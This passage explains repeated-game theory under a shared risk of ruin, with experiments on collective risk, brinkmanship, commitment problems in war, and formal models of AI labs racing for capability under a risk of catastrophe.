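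Fearon notes that evidence of this kind is biased. States that expect any treaty to fail don't negotiate seriously, so studies of serious negotiations will tend to find that the terms were a bigger obstacle than enforcement. He therefore looked at arms control over two decades, including periods without serious talks. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union rejected inspections, and monitoring was an obstacle. Satellites later made it possible to check limits on missiles, and the main difficulty in the talks that led to the 1972 agreements was deciding which weapons to count and where to set the limits.

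Even in the 1950s, monitoring may not have been the main problem. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't sustain the arms race indefinitely and that the United States shouldn't give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to outlast an opponent in a war of attrition. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Dulles's memo supports Fearon's reading, but one official's reasoning can't establish why the two superpowers didn't agree.

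A broader comparison also fits the theory. States often quickly reach short-term agreements such as plans to stabilise a currency, while border disputes can last for decades. But these cases differ in many ways besides how long an agreement is expected to last. Domestic politics and the complexity of the issues can also slow negotiations, and Fearon acknowledges that discount rates are very hard to measure.

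In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley avoided the measurement problem by setting the chance of another round in a laboratory. When the players' bargaining strength was due to change, a higher chance of continued play led to more costly breakdowns. A player who expected to become weaker had reason to fight early, because the other player couldn't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. This mechanism differs from Fearon's.

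Suppose Column has a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight now but only 30 per cent from the next round on. Fighting costs Column 0.2, and the winner keeps a resource worth 1 a round forever. At a discount factor of 0.8, fighting now is worth 3.3 to Column. Peace is worth at most 2.04, even if Column takes the whole resource this round, because it then receives only what its weaker position can secure, so it fights. At a discount factor of 0.25, fighting is worth 0.73 and peace up to 1.05, so the players can avoid a fight.

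Tingley's experiment is good evidence that a longer future can make agreement harder, but it doesn't test whether players hold out longer for better terms. The case for Fearon's mechanism rests mainly on his model and on negotiations that fit it. Together, the experiment, the model and the negotiations make it likely that a shared interest in continued play sometimes delays cooperation as well as supporting it. States may therefore find it hardest to create the international institutions they expect to be strongest, because the rules they first agree on will bind them for longest.

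## When the players' own choices can end the game

So far, Row and Column have had a fixed chance of playing another round, but in many rivalries that chance depends on what the players do. A defection may ruin both players, a player may leave for another partner, or one player may defeat the other for good. These endings have very different effects on cooperation.

### Ruin for everyone

Suppose the first defection destroys the game. A player who defects alone gets 5 in that round, and both players get 0 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when

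R/(1 − δ) ≥ T, or δ ≥ (T − R)/T.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. It is lower because ruin leaves the defector with 0 a round instead of the 1 from permanent mutual defection. The difference is small because mutual defection is already a harsh punishment in this game. If mutual defection paid 2.8, the grim-trigger threshold would be about 0.91, while the threshold with ruin would stay at 0.4. The prospect of ruin adds most to the incentive to cooperate when players have only weak ways to punish each other.

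Players still need to trust each other when defection ends the game. If Row expects Column to defect this round, the game will end whatever Row does, so Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. At δ = 0.5, Row should cooperate only if Column is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. At δ = 0.9, 4 per cent is enough.

Most dangerous actions make ruin more likely but not certain. At δ = 0.9, the later rounds of cooperation are worth 27 today. If nobody retaliates, a player who gains 2 by defecting comes out ahead on average whenever the defection's chance of ending the game is below 2/27, or about 7.4 per cent.

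In a group of ten players with the same payoffs, the defector bears only a tenth of the damage, like a herder on the shared pasture. A 5 per cent risk of ruin lowers the group's expected payoff by 13.5 but the defector's by only 1.35. If all ten defect for this reason, the game has a 40 per cent chance of ending in each round.

When one player is reckless, the others also have less reason to be careful. If nine players each run a 5 per cent risk of ending the game each round, the probability that none of them ends it is 0.63, which cuts the tenth player's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.57. Even if each later round still paid 3, the future would be worth only 3.9 to that player, who would then gain by defecting unless doing so had more than a 51 per cent chance of ending the game.

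Retaliation could still deter these defections, as it does in games without ruin, but only if the other players can see who took the risk and the game lasts long enough for them to respond.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

Experimenters have studied this problem by giving groups money that they may lose unless they jointly pay enough to prevent a disaster. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it, depending on the treatment. The middle columns of the table show what each student could expect to keep.

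| Risk of loss if the group fails | If everyone pays €20 | If nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at a 90 per cent risk are evidence of a problem with cooperation, because each member of a successful group could expect to keep five times as much as a member of a group that paid nothing. The groups that failed at this risk came close to the target. At a 10 per cent risk, a group does better on average by paying nothing, so the failures there aren't evidence of such a problem.

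In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when people don't know exactly how much they must contribute to avoid a shared loss. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips, plus a separate €20 they couldn't spend. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

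In some treatments the group needed exactly 150 chips. In others, a spinning wheel set the threshold after everyone had contributed, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. The researchers also varied whether the loss was a fixed €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20.

| Threshold | Loss | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
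| 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop groups from preventing the disaster, but uncertainty about the threshold did. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine students contribute 15 each, the tenth can prevent the disaster by doing the same, which costs €6 and saves €15. Everyone contributing 15 chips is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone contributing nothing.

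When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This reduction is worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 including the chip's ordinary return. The group gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the student who buys it loses €0.80, so the uncertain threshold turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

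Students also kept their pledges far more often when they knew the threshold. With a known threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least as much as they had pledged. With an unknown one, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged when the loss was fixed, and 75 per cent when it was random. The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold each did so because one member contributed far less than promised.

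Better information about the threshold helps only if it is very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a follow-up in which the Magdeburg researchers narrowed the range of possible thresholds. No group avoided disaster when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but 40 per cent of groups did when it lay between 145 and 155.

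Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could help groups that started out uncertain about the threshold avoid disaster. They had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six, most of which knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Before round six, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and even that didn't reliably prevent disaster.

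All of these experiments used small sums and gave players little or no chance to punish one another. They are good evidence that a shared danger doesn't produce cooperation by itself, but they can't show what groups would do if they had more at stake and time to build institutions.

### Brinkmanship

A player can also use the shared danger to win concessions. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be disastrous for the state that made it. Schelling proposed a more credible alternative, "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatening state creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls but that the other side can end by giving way.

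Schelling's simplest example is a quarrel in a rowing boat. If one passenger threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat, but might if the first starts rocking the boat. Schelling called this tactic brinkmanship. He compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, where nobody knows exactly how likely the next step is to cause a fall. A player at the edge of a sheer cliff could only threaten to jump, which would be no more believable than the passenger's threat to drown them both.

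When a threat is meant to make an opponent do something, the risk has to be small, because the risk starts before the opponent has had time to comply. Even a 1 per cent risk of war each week adds up to 41 per cent over a year. A modest risk is also safer if the threatening side has misjudged its opponent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that when a state isn't sure whether its rival can be deterred, the best threat often makes retaliation less than certain.

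If both sides can endure the risk, brinkmanship becomes a war of attrition like those in bargaining. Suppose two states want a concession worth 20, and each would lose 1,000 in a war. Until one gives way, the hazard rate of war, meaning the chance per week that it breaks out if it hasn't already, is 1 per cent. Waiting therefore brings each state an expected loss of 10 a week from war, so a state is indifferent between waiting and conceding if its rival concedes at a rate of 0.5 a week. If both concede at this rate, the crisis has a 1 in 101 chance of ending in war.

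Doubling the hazard rate wouldn't change that figure, because both states would concede twice as fast. Raising the prize from 20 to 200 would increase the chance of war to 1 in 11, because each state would hold out longer.

In real crises, the risk can also rise without anyone choosing to raise it. If both sides put their forces on alert as a precaution, a false alarm becomes more dangerous. Schelling also argued that governments can't fully predict their own decisions, which depend on incomplete information and on who happens to be present.

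He believed that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky. This is hard to test because a peaceful outcome is weak evidence of how dangerous a crisis was. If ten crises each carried a 5 per cent risk of war, there would still be a 60 per cent chance that all ten ended peacefully.

### Leaving for a new partner

A player who leaves a relationship may start another one. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) models a large society in which pairs form at random and either partner can end the relationship after each round. A player can therefore cheat a partner, leave, and meet a stranger who doesn't know about the cheating.

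If everyone cooperated from the first meeting, a player who cheated and left every time would get 5 a round while the others got 3. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are therefore not Nash equilibria here, because the cheater leaves before the punishment begins.

One remedy is to make new relationships less attractive than established ones. Suppose new partners defect against each other for a fixed number of rounds before they start cooperating, and players leave any partner who departs from this pattern. Suppose each player has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, so an intact partnership has an 81 per cent chance of lasting another round. With one round of initial defection, an established partner can expect a total payoff of 28.2 by staying and 28.6 by cheating and leaving. With two rounds, the figures are 26.7 and 25.8, so the partner stays. The second round of defection makes cooperation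 possible, but the average payoff is 2.3 a round instead of 3.

Employers and lenders can achieve something similar by starting new relationships on poor terms. It also helps if new partners are hard to find, which is why economists have argued that unemployment discourages workers from shirking.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found another deterrent to cheating, which lets many pairs cooperate from the start. Some players cooperate immediately, while others defect in the first round and cooperate later. Two players of the same kind stay together, but a mixed pair breaks up, so a cheater who leaves a good partner risks meeting someone of the other kind. In one example, about 88 per cent of the players looking for partners in a stable population cooperate immediately, and players earn more than they would if everyone had to build trust first.

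In a follow-up model by Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki, established partners can give each other reference letters. These letters can shorten the trial period further, even though nobody can verify their contents. All of these results depend on a large supply of strangers. A company with only two or three possible partners can't easily cheat one without the others finding out.

### A victory that ends the rivalry

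Cooperation is hardest to sustain when a defection might eliminate the rival. Suppose a defector gets T in the current round, wins a prize worth V today and never faces the other player again. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + V.

At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30, so it fails once the prize V exceeds 25. At δ = 0.99, it is worth 300, and V would have to exceed 295 for it to fail.

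More patience makes a one-off prize easier to resist but raises the value of a lasting one. If the winner gets v in every later round, V equals δv/(1 − δ), and cooperation requires v to be at most 5 − 2/δ. That limit is 2.78 at δ = 0.9 and stays below 3 for any δ below 1, so a player who could take the whole joint payoff of 6 a round would defect however patient they were.

In practice an attempt at victory can fail, and fighting is destructive. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) models war as a lottery that eliminates one of two states. The winner takes all the territory, but the fighting destroys some of its value. If each state has an even chance of winning and fighting destroys 20 per cent of the value, war gives each an average of 40 per cent of the original value. Both would rather divide the territory equally. Even if they couldn't divide it, both would do better by drawing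 lots than by fighting, provided the loser would accept the result.

The prospect of decisive victory thus doesn't explain war by itself. The problem, in Powell's account, is the one in Tingley's experiment, where a player about to grow stronger couldn't credibly promise restraint. Suppose state 1's chance of winning will rise from p to p + Δ. State 2 can fight now for an average of (1 − p)(1 − d), or wait and receive what state 1 leaves it later, which is 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). If state 2 is very patient, fighting is better when

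Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d = 0.2, this means a rise of more than 25 percentage points. For example, if state 1's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 80 per cent, state 2 gets 0.4 by fighting now and 0.36 by waiting.

Powell shows that the same condition covers two other causes of war. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 points compared with being attacked, a state that stops to negotiate gives its rival that advantage. States may also be bargaining over a source of power, such as a mountain pass, and giving it up weakens a state in every later negotiation. If power shifts smoothly as territory changes hands, the states can avoid war through a series of small concessions, but a single transfer that shifts a state's chance of winning by more than 25 points can prevent agreement.

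This theory helps explain cases that misunderstanding explains poorly. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually know each other's strength and resolve. Powell also argues that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain about Hitler's aims. He accepts that uncertainty mattered earlier in the 1930s, so the two explanations can apply to different stages of the same conflict.

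Leaders may also gain from a victory that leaves their country worse off. Suppose whoever holds power gets 80 per cent of the country's resources, whoever is out of power gets the rest, and the leader has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power under a peace that gives the country half the territory. That peace is worth 0.25 to the leader. If winning a war would raise the chance of staying in power to 90 per cent, fighting is worth about 0.30 to the leader, even though it lowers the country's expected share from 0.5 to 0.4.

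War can become attractive even when power isn't shifting, because deterring a rival costs money every year. If each state in the example has half the territory but must spend 0.1 a year on weapons to keep it, peace leaves it with 0.4. War would yield the same on average if the winner could then disarm, so any higher cost of deterrence makes war the better choice. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that if the cost of deterrence continued indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. The United States didn't attack, but the letter shows that a government can consider ending a rivalry even when it expects deterrence to work.

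## Models of AI labs that compete under a shared risk of catastrophe

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, may face several of these endings at once. Each wants to get ahead of its rivals, perhaps permanently, but a model that escapes human control could ruin them all. Economists have recently built formal models of this rivalry. The newest are preprints and working papers, and their numbers come from assumptions rather than data on real labs.

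*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model. Several teams race once to build a powerful AI, and each decides how far to cut its safety precautions to go faster. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its level of precaution. If the AI causes a disaster, every team gets nothing.

Suppose one of two teams is 0.2 ahead in skill, on a scale where full precautions set a team back by 1, and each team gets nothing if the other wins. If the leader took precautions of 0.5, the other team could win by taking slightly less than 0.3. The leader can be sure of not being overtaken only if it cuts its own precautions to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Adding teams can therefore raise the danger, because it makes a close rival more likely. More information about each other's abilities can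 also raise it, because teams then know when they have a close rival.

Because this race happens only once, no team can respond to what another does. A team that wanted to slow down could not wait to see whether its rival slowed down too, or threaten to speed up again if the rival did not.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a preprint from September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh analyse two firms that each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. If the more capable firm is above it, disaster becomes possible, with a hazard rate that depends on how far above it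 that firm is. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

Until a catastrophe occurs, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its profit rises at the proportional rate α as its own capability grows and falls at the rate β as its rival's grows. Since α is greater than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. In the example used here, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and the discount rate r is 3.

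The hazard can change as the firms move away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard, written h here. It is the constant hazard under which racing forever from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard.

Payoffs here are per unit of a firm's current profit. If two tied firms pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 and they face no risk, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each. If they race forever, their profits grow at α − β = 1 until disaster strikes, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + h) = 1/(2 + h) to each.

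Pacing is therefore worth more than racing if h is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Below that value, pacing from a tie can't last, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing. It gets exactly that payoff if its rival keeps up, and more if its rival falls behind.

If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, slowing down to the threshold means giving up growth of (1 − g)α = 1 while the rival's progress continues to reduce the firm's profit. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if h is above 1. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, which is what each firm gains when the other slows down too.

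| Effective hazard | Racing by both | Pacing by both |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Can't last from a tie |
| 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

In these equilibria, firms respond only to current capabilities and the threshold. Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a kind of stag hunt. Both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

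### Slowing down first

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, one firm is on the safety threshold, and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader can race at once or pace while its rival catches up. Its gain from pacing depends on what the rival does once it has caught up.

| Leader's plan | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | Races | 0.3448 |
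| Pace until the rival catches up, then keep pacing | Catches up, then paces | 0.3699 |
| Pace until the rival catches up, then race | Races throughout | 0.3396 |

The rival gains on the leader at a speed of 1/2, so it catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profit stays level because its own progress adds as much as the rival's takes away. The leader's profits over this period are worth 0.150. The payoff after the rival catches up has a discount weight of 0.549 and is worth 0.4 if both firms pace and 0.3448 if both race.

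The leader loses little if it slows down and its rival doesn't, and it gains about five times that amount if the rival joins in. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 17 per cent likely to join in after catching up. If the leader is sure that its rival will always race, it races too, even though disaster is then certain eventually. In this example, the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, and two firms that start racing at the threshold have a 50 per cent chance of disaster within 0.66 units of time.

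The equilibrium that supports pacing doesn't lead to pacing from every starting point. In it, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, so a leader that slows down gives up its lead. If the hazard were 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, a leader on the threshold would slow down only if its lead was smaller than about 0.29, and would otherwise race forever.

Firms already above the threshold have another reason not to stop. Their existing models remain dangerous during a pause, until safety research catches up. With the same flat hazard, two tied firms would wait only if the threshold could reach them within about 0.12 units of time. If it took longer, each would prefer to keep racing and earn profits for as long as the profits lasted.

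Pacing is easier to sustain when the technology is more dangerous, firms are more patient or safety advances faster. Faster safety progress helps because a firm then gives up less growth by pacing. With a flat hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

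### The threat of a race

Firms that can respond to the whole history of play can also use grim trigger, racing forever after any departure from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh proved that if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold exactly when each firm prefers permanent pacing to mutual racing at every level of capability. The threat is credible because racing is then a best reply to a rival that races.

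In the example, this condition is again that h must be at least 0.5, so the threat doesn't extend pacing to less dangerous technologies. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, there is no separate temptation to overcome, because a firm that speeds up gets no head start on a rival that reacts instantly. As with other forms of grim trigger, the firms might renegotiate after a brief departure and return to pacing.

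Fudenberg and Koh proved that racing can be the only possible outcome at low hazards when firms discount the future heavily enough. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5, so the proof doesn't cover the example above.

More patient firms can sometimes do better than pacing. If the hazard is a constant between the two cutoffs and r + h is below α, then in some equilibria the firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, accept some risk of disaster, and both get more than they would by pacing. The most profitable cooperation for the firms may therefore not be the safest.

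### How much secrecy pacing can survive

A lab can also use a new model internally before its rivals know how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag L, during which a new model is hidden from the rival and affects neither profits nor risk. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, as late discovery does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

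For a flat hazard h and the numbers above, their formula for the value of cheating reduces to

1/(1.5 + h) − [1/(1.5 + h) − 1/(2 + h)] × e^(−(1.5 + h)L).

With no lag, the payoff from cheating equals the racing payoff, 1/(2 + h). As the lag grows, it approaches 1/(1.5 + h), the payoff from racing against a firm that paces forever. Firms can sustain pacing as long as the payoff from cheating is no more than 0.4.

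| Effective hazard | Longest lag that still permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Below 0.5, no lag is short enough. At 1 or above, a firm prefers to pace whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to observe the rival. Between 0.5 and 1, firms gain from being able to show each other what they are developing before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each lab could do this. They give the example of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

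Their calculation probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it treats a hidden model as harmless until release. If an internal model could cause a disaster, a secret race would expose both firms to that risk, and one of them would have no chance to respond.

The lags also shouldn't be read as months or years. If one unit of time were a year, profits would nearly triple each year in a race, but the firms would value a payoff a year away at only 5 per cent of its size. If one unit were 30 years, the discount rate would be a more ordinary 10 per cent a year, but profits would grow by only about 3 per cent a year. The discount rate in the model must exceed the growth rate of profits in a joint race, so the model is hard to match to a fast-growing industry.

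### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier preprint by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that each develop at full speed until they stop, after which they cannot restart. Only developing new technology carries risk, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep earning profits from their existing models. In effect, disaster strikes when the leading firm crosses some unknown level of capability.

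A firm wants to continue as long as progress would raise its profits at a proportional rate greater than the hazard. In one example, progress raises the value of the prize at a rate of 0.3, and a firm also gains by taking a larger share of the prize from its rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4 per unit of time. When the two firms are level, the gain in share adds 0.5 to the 0.3, so they want to continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, at time 3.47. If one firm had never left the starting point, the other would stop at time 1.91, because it would already have most of the prize.

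In every equilibrium, the final level of capability lies between these two limits. The chance that disaster strikes by the time capability reaches the lower limit is 44 per cent, rising to 78 per cent by the upper limit. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh work out for this kind of contest, moderate competition for shares takes both firms to the upper limit.

The firms don't go past the upper limit, provided each can see immediately when the other stops. At that limit, a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too, so either firm can end the race by itself.

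This reasoning fails if firms are slow enough to detect that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues to develop and create risk, so racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. But each firm would rather stop second, so they can still overshoot the upper limit by an amount that shrinks as detection improves.

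Whether firms stop racing also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did, but that suspect each other of being a type that never stops, much as local rivals suspect Selten's chain store of being committed to fighting. When suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. When it is weak, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

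At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop early. It reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. The equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough.

### Why labs race in Gan's model

Unlike those two models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a preprint from November, gives dates and probabilities for a particular race, between three labs. Gan asks what makes this race so fast. It covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

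Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Moving more slowly gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each level of capability, but the labs also spend longer with risky models. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize worth as much as their other business combined. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by 2.5.

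Gan compares the race with a common rule, the single research share that would maximise the labs' total payoff. Suppose delaying all three labs by a month would lower their cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the takeoff period, by V. Under the common rule, the delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. The prize doesn't affect this choice because one of the labs will win it either way.

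A lab that delays alone lowers the industry's hazard by only V/3. It loses 0.0025 to discounting and another 0.025 through worse odds of winning the prize. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 0.0275, so V must be at least 0.0825, which is 33 times the minimum under the common rule.

Labs therefore race both because they compete for the prize and because each lab counts only part of the hazard its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The table shows what happens when one or both of these causes are removed. The takeoff period in the second row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

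| Forces at work | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent. The order matters because the two effects multiply: a lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much benefit before it will give up any advantage in the contest. The contest's average share across both orders is 65 per cent of the gap.

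The common rule in the table would almost stop capability research. If labs could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best common rule would have them put 7.7 per cent of computing power into research. The chance of catastrophe would then be 47 per cent.

### One lab's restraint and open publication

Gan calculates that if one lab alone adopted the common rule's research share, its two rivals would slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule binding all three. The restrained lab would also want to speed up again. For the same reason, Gan argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, wouldn't slow the race.

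When one lab slows down a little, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. With N labs, they slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's other business, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times the other business, and with five, more than fifteen times. Gan's three labs are exactly at the threshold, so a very small slowdown by one has no effect on the others, although a large one does.

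Requiring more safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, but labs respond by racing harder, which offsets part of the gain. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, and the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow down to the common rule's pace without any agreement on speed. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also add to the hazard at every lab, so each lab would no longer ignore part of the damage its research causes.

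Gan treats this as an ideal case. If labs published late or kept some findings private, they would again have a reason to race. The model also leaves out that publication would help foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh propose a different measure, which is to let outsiders observe how fast a lab is moving. This would help rivals respond to a race without giving them the research.

### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

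Gan takes three of the model's inputs from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the 18 months of racing, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the number of labs. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and sets how strongly the prize rewards speed to match that assumption. The 69 months is the model's result given these inputs. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and reports using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code.

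The results depend heavily on how dangerous the takeoff period is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it by only 21 percentage points, to about 4 per cent. The contest then accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average, which is less than the hazard externality does.

The calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs' research share beyond 50 per cent, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest. This limit matters because surveys of AI researchers have reported median estimates of catastrophic risk of 5 to 10 per cent, although the surveys didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed.

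It also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, so a lab can avoid more of it by moving quickly through the dangerous stages. 50 per cent is then not an equilibrium at any reward for speed, because a lab would do better by either almost stopping or racing as hard as possible. This doesn't mean that short takeoffs are safer, since labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95 per cent of their computing power into research if the reward for speed stays at its original level.

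The case for slowing down also depends on safety research making steady progress in the meantime. If it made none, delay would only lengthen the labs' exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's calibration neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The speed at which the safety threshold moves plays a similar role in Fudenberg and Koh's September model.

### Racing for something with a negative value

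Labs may keep racing even when each would prefer that nobody reached the goal. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms competing to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. With enough firms in the market, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

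A firm may race even when winning has a negative expected value, because leaving the race doesn't protect it from a catastrophe. Suppose the winner gains 10 if it succeeds, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and whoever wins has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that leaves the race to a single rival still faces the 40 per cent risk and expects −8. If it races with an even chance of winning, it expects −5, so it races. Both firms would get 0 if neither raced.

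In the preprint *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a related model to explain why the United States and China are accelerating investment in AI despite acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. The model is a preemption game, in which each state has reason to move early to avoid losing the prize to the other.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then increase both speed and safety. This suggests that limiting computing power would not automatically reduce risk.

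They are more optimistic than Gan about what one firm can achieve. In their model, if a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The two papers can reach different conclusions because, under Gan's condition, how competitors respond depends on the size of the prize and the number of rivals. Credibility also matters because in Gan's model a lab that made a voluntary promise would gain by breaking it.

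### How the assumptions affect the conclusions

| Model | Competitors | What each one chooses | What ends the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Two or more | Precautions, once | The first AI, safe or not |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July | Two | When to stop for good | Nothing except disaster |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Two | Speed, at every moment | Nothing except disaster |
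| Gan | Two or more | One research share for the whole period | Catastrophe or the end of the takeoff |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Varies | Speed and safety, once | Reaching AGI |

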